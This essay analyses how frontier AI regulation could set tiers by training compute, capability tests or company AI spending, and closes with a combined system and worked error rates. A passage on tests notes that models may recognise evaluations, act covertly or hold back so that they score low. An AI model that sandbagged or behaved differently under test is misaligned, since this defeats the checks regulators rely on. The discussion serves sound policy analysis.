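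An AI regulator could copy part of this. The operator of a research reactor assumes an accident worse than any credible one, and an AI developer could likewise assume that criminals have stolen the model and removed its safeguards. Testers would then measure how much the model helps. Suppose volunteers with basic training complete the main steps of making a weapon in 1 in 1,000 attempts without the model and 4 in 1,000 with it. If 50 groups a year tried, the model would add

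50 × (0.004 − 0.001) = 0.15 attacks a year

These numbers are invented, and a real test would have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. Even a perfect test would supply only the figures in brackets, not the number of groups that would try, which nobody knows. If that number could be anywhere from 5 to 500, the estimate ranges from 0.015 to 1.5 attacks a year. Reactor engineers also make uncertain assumptions, but they can measure how much radioactive material a core holds and how it travels through air.

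Regulators could set the limit on the measured help alone and leave out the number of attackers, which would make the test repeatable. Anthropic's weapons thresholds do roughly this, but they use words such as "significantly" instead of a number, which makes outside checking difficult. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that few outsiders verify companies' safety claims, partly because the companies have not made claims specific enough to verify.

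### Tests that models outgrow

A capability tier also needs tests that stay hard enough as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

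Each new set of tasks is expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of timing two human specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

That could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. At the present rate, the best public models would go from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month. The FAA, by contrast, can use the same 90-second evacuation test on one airliner after another.

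The measurements are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour result could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, so the same model could fall on either side of a 24-hour legal threshold. At METR's doubling rate, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress.

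The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons is good evidence that AI is improving fast, but a legal threshold needs a reliable figure for a particular model at a particular time.

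METR's tests also work best where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A tier based on coding tests could therefore overrate a model whose danger depends on judgement, or miss an improvement in judgement.

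### Tests that models recognise, and results that come late

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limitations of its own assessment: its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may be better at acting covertly than it believes. A high score on a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back. This is a problem for tiers based on tested capability, since low scores would put a model in a lighter tier.

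Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. The EU responded by adding tests on the road. AI testers can likewise study how models behave in everyday use. They can also train a copy of a model to do its best on a task. But a model might learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it or its developer knowing, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose and investigators could find it.

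Even an honest test result comes late, because most tests need a trained model. Developers can test partly trained versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until training ends.

They also argue that if a dangerous test result brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The damage could be serious, because governments currently depend on these companies for much of what they know about AI risks. The answer is to require the tests before anyone knows the results, so the rule for who must run them has to be based on something other than capability.

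### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the developer itself for that purpose. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Their sample legal text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

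The main argument for basing tiers on the company is that companies change more slowly than models. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in 2024, the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers would have had to rewrite a compute threshold set at that level to cover o1-mini, but OpenAI was already an obvious company to regulate.

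Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A foreign government could steal a new training method from a careless developer and build its own powerful system. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but the two together could be a serious threat. A team of many small models raises the same problem.

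Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it has found, and file an extra report before a decision that could add substantial risk.

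Some proponents of basing tiers on the company compare AI companies with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. AI services also change after release, so the comparison is fair. Aviation certifies both the product and the company, with a type certificate for the aircraft design and an air carrier certificate for the airline.

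A spending test tracks the risky activity more closely than a revenue test. Revenue appears in ordinary accounts and shows roughly what a company can afford, but a laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells anything. Regulators could identify such a laboratory earlier from its planned spending. But a spending test requires a legal definition of AI research, and a company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice.

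Small but dangerous developers are a harder problem. A company that spends $80 million a year might train an efficient model that can help people make biological weapons, then publish its weights. The spending test would exempt the company, and rules for large developers would not cover the people who download the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in society's defences, and argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to regulate large companies, but it doesn't justify exempting everyone else.

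### Two comparisons of the options

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four kinds and give a precedent for each.

| Kind of threshold | AI example | Precedent | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with up to 10 employees skip some injury records | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute | US air pollution permits, at 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate |
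| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of threshold that fits the law's purpose. An exemption meant to help start-ups should depend on company size, while a rule against misuse should depend on what the model can do. They also ask how early the developer can know the figure a threshold uses, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier AI law in New York let companies decide whether it applied, and outsiders could not tell an exempt company from one that was ignoring the law.

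They caution against general measures of company size. DeepSeek built a highly influential model despite its small size, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have few employees by the standards of large firms. A test of total size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. These objections are strong against head count and total revenue but weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only AI spending. An efficient developer could still stay below that test's $1 billion threshold.

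Bommasani and colleagues consider risk tests and measures of real-world impact the most promising basis for safety rules, but think neither is ready yet. Experts disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, only as an initial filter alongside other criteria.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Brundage and colleagues chose this definition because it describes what they care about, though they admit that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Oddly, the one-year window covers more systems when AI improves quickly, because a year's progress then spans a wider range of scores, and fewer when progress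 slows.

A narrow biology model could score badly on general tests and still be dangerous, so they suggest several thresholds, any one of which would require an audit. They also propose letting expert officials quickly exempt companies that a threshold catches by mistake. They recommend a basic audit for frontier AI in general, and a more thorough one, with more access to confidential information, for the companies closest to the state of the art.

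Both works favour combining measures. The two are not fully independent, because Bommasani, Ball and Ramakrishnan all co-wrote the auditing paper with many others. That paper notes that its contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### A combined system

A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test, the test results to decide which safeguards they need, and the developer's size to decide how much auditing and reporting it must do. For example, a law could require outside tests for every general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, and for any smaller model that an expert panel flags. Testers would work with the safeguards switched off. If a model gave significant help with known weapons, its developer would have to install strong filters and protect the weights from theft. Developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI would also face a yearly company-wide audit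 and file quarterly reports. Smaller developers would file one safety case per model, and the government would pay for their tests.

| Developer and AI spending | Training compute | Test result | Safeguards | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, $8 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | No significant help | Basic | Full |
| Large company, $8 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Significant help | Strong | Full |
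| Start-up, $60 million | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Significant help | Strong | Light |
| University laboratory, $2 million | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | Not tested | None | None |

The start-up would have less paperwork but would need the same safeguards as the large company, because its model could do as much harm. It also could not publish the weights, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters. For a business built on open models, that restriction would be a much heavier burden than the paperwork.

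This system would still put some models in the wrong tier. If the university's small model turned out to be good at designing toxins, it would escape unless the panel noticed it. Among the models that do reach the testers, errors are likely in both directions. Suppose 40 models pass the compute screen in a year and 5 of them are dangerous. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, the expected numbers with strong safeguards are

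dangerous models: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

harmless models: 35 × 0.1 = 3.5

Nearly half the models under the stricter rules would not belong there. Quick exemptions could release some of them, but would do nothing about dangerous models that passed. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five gets through is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The errors might well not be independent. Models that learned to recognise one standard test could all pass it, and a regulator that relied on that test would see five reassuring results. A model can also change tier after an accurate test if its developer gives it new tools, lets it reason for longer or connects it to other models. The regulator could require a new test after each major change, but it would then have to define a major change. That difficulty led Ball and Ramakrishnan to propose regulating companies.
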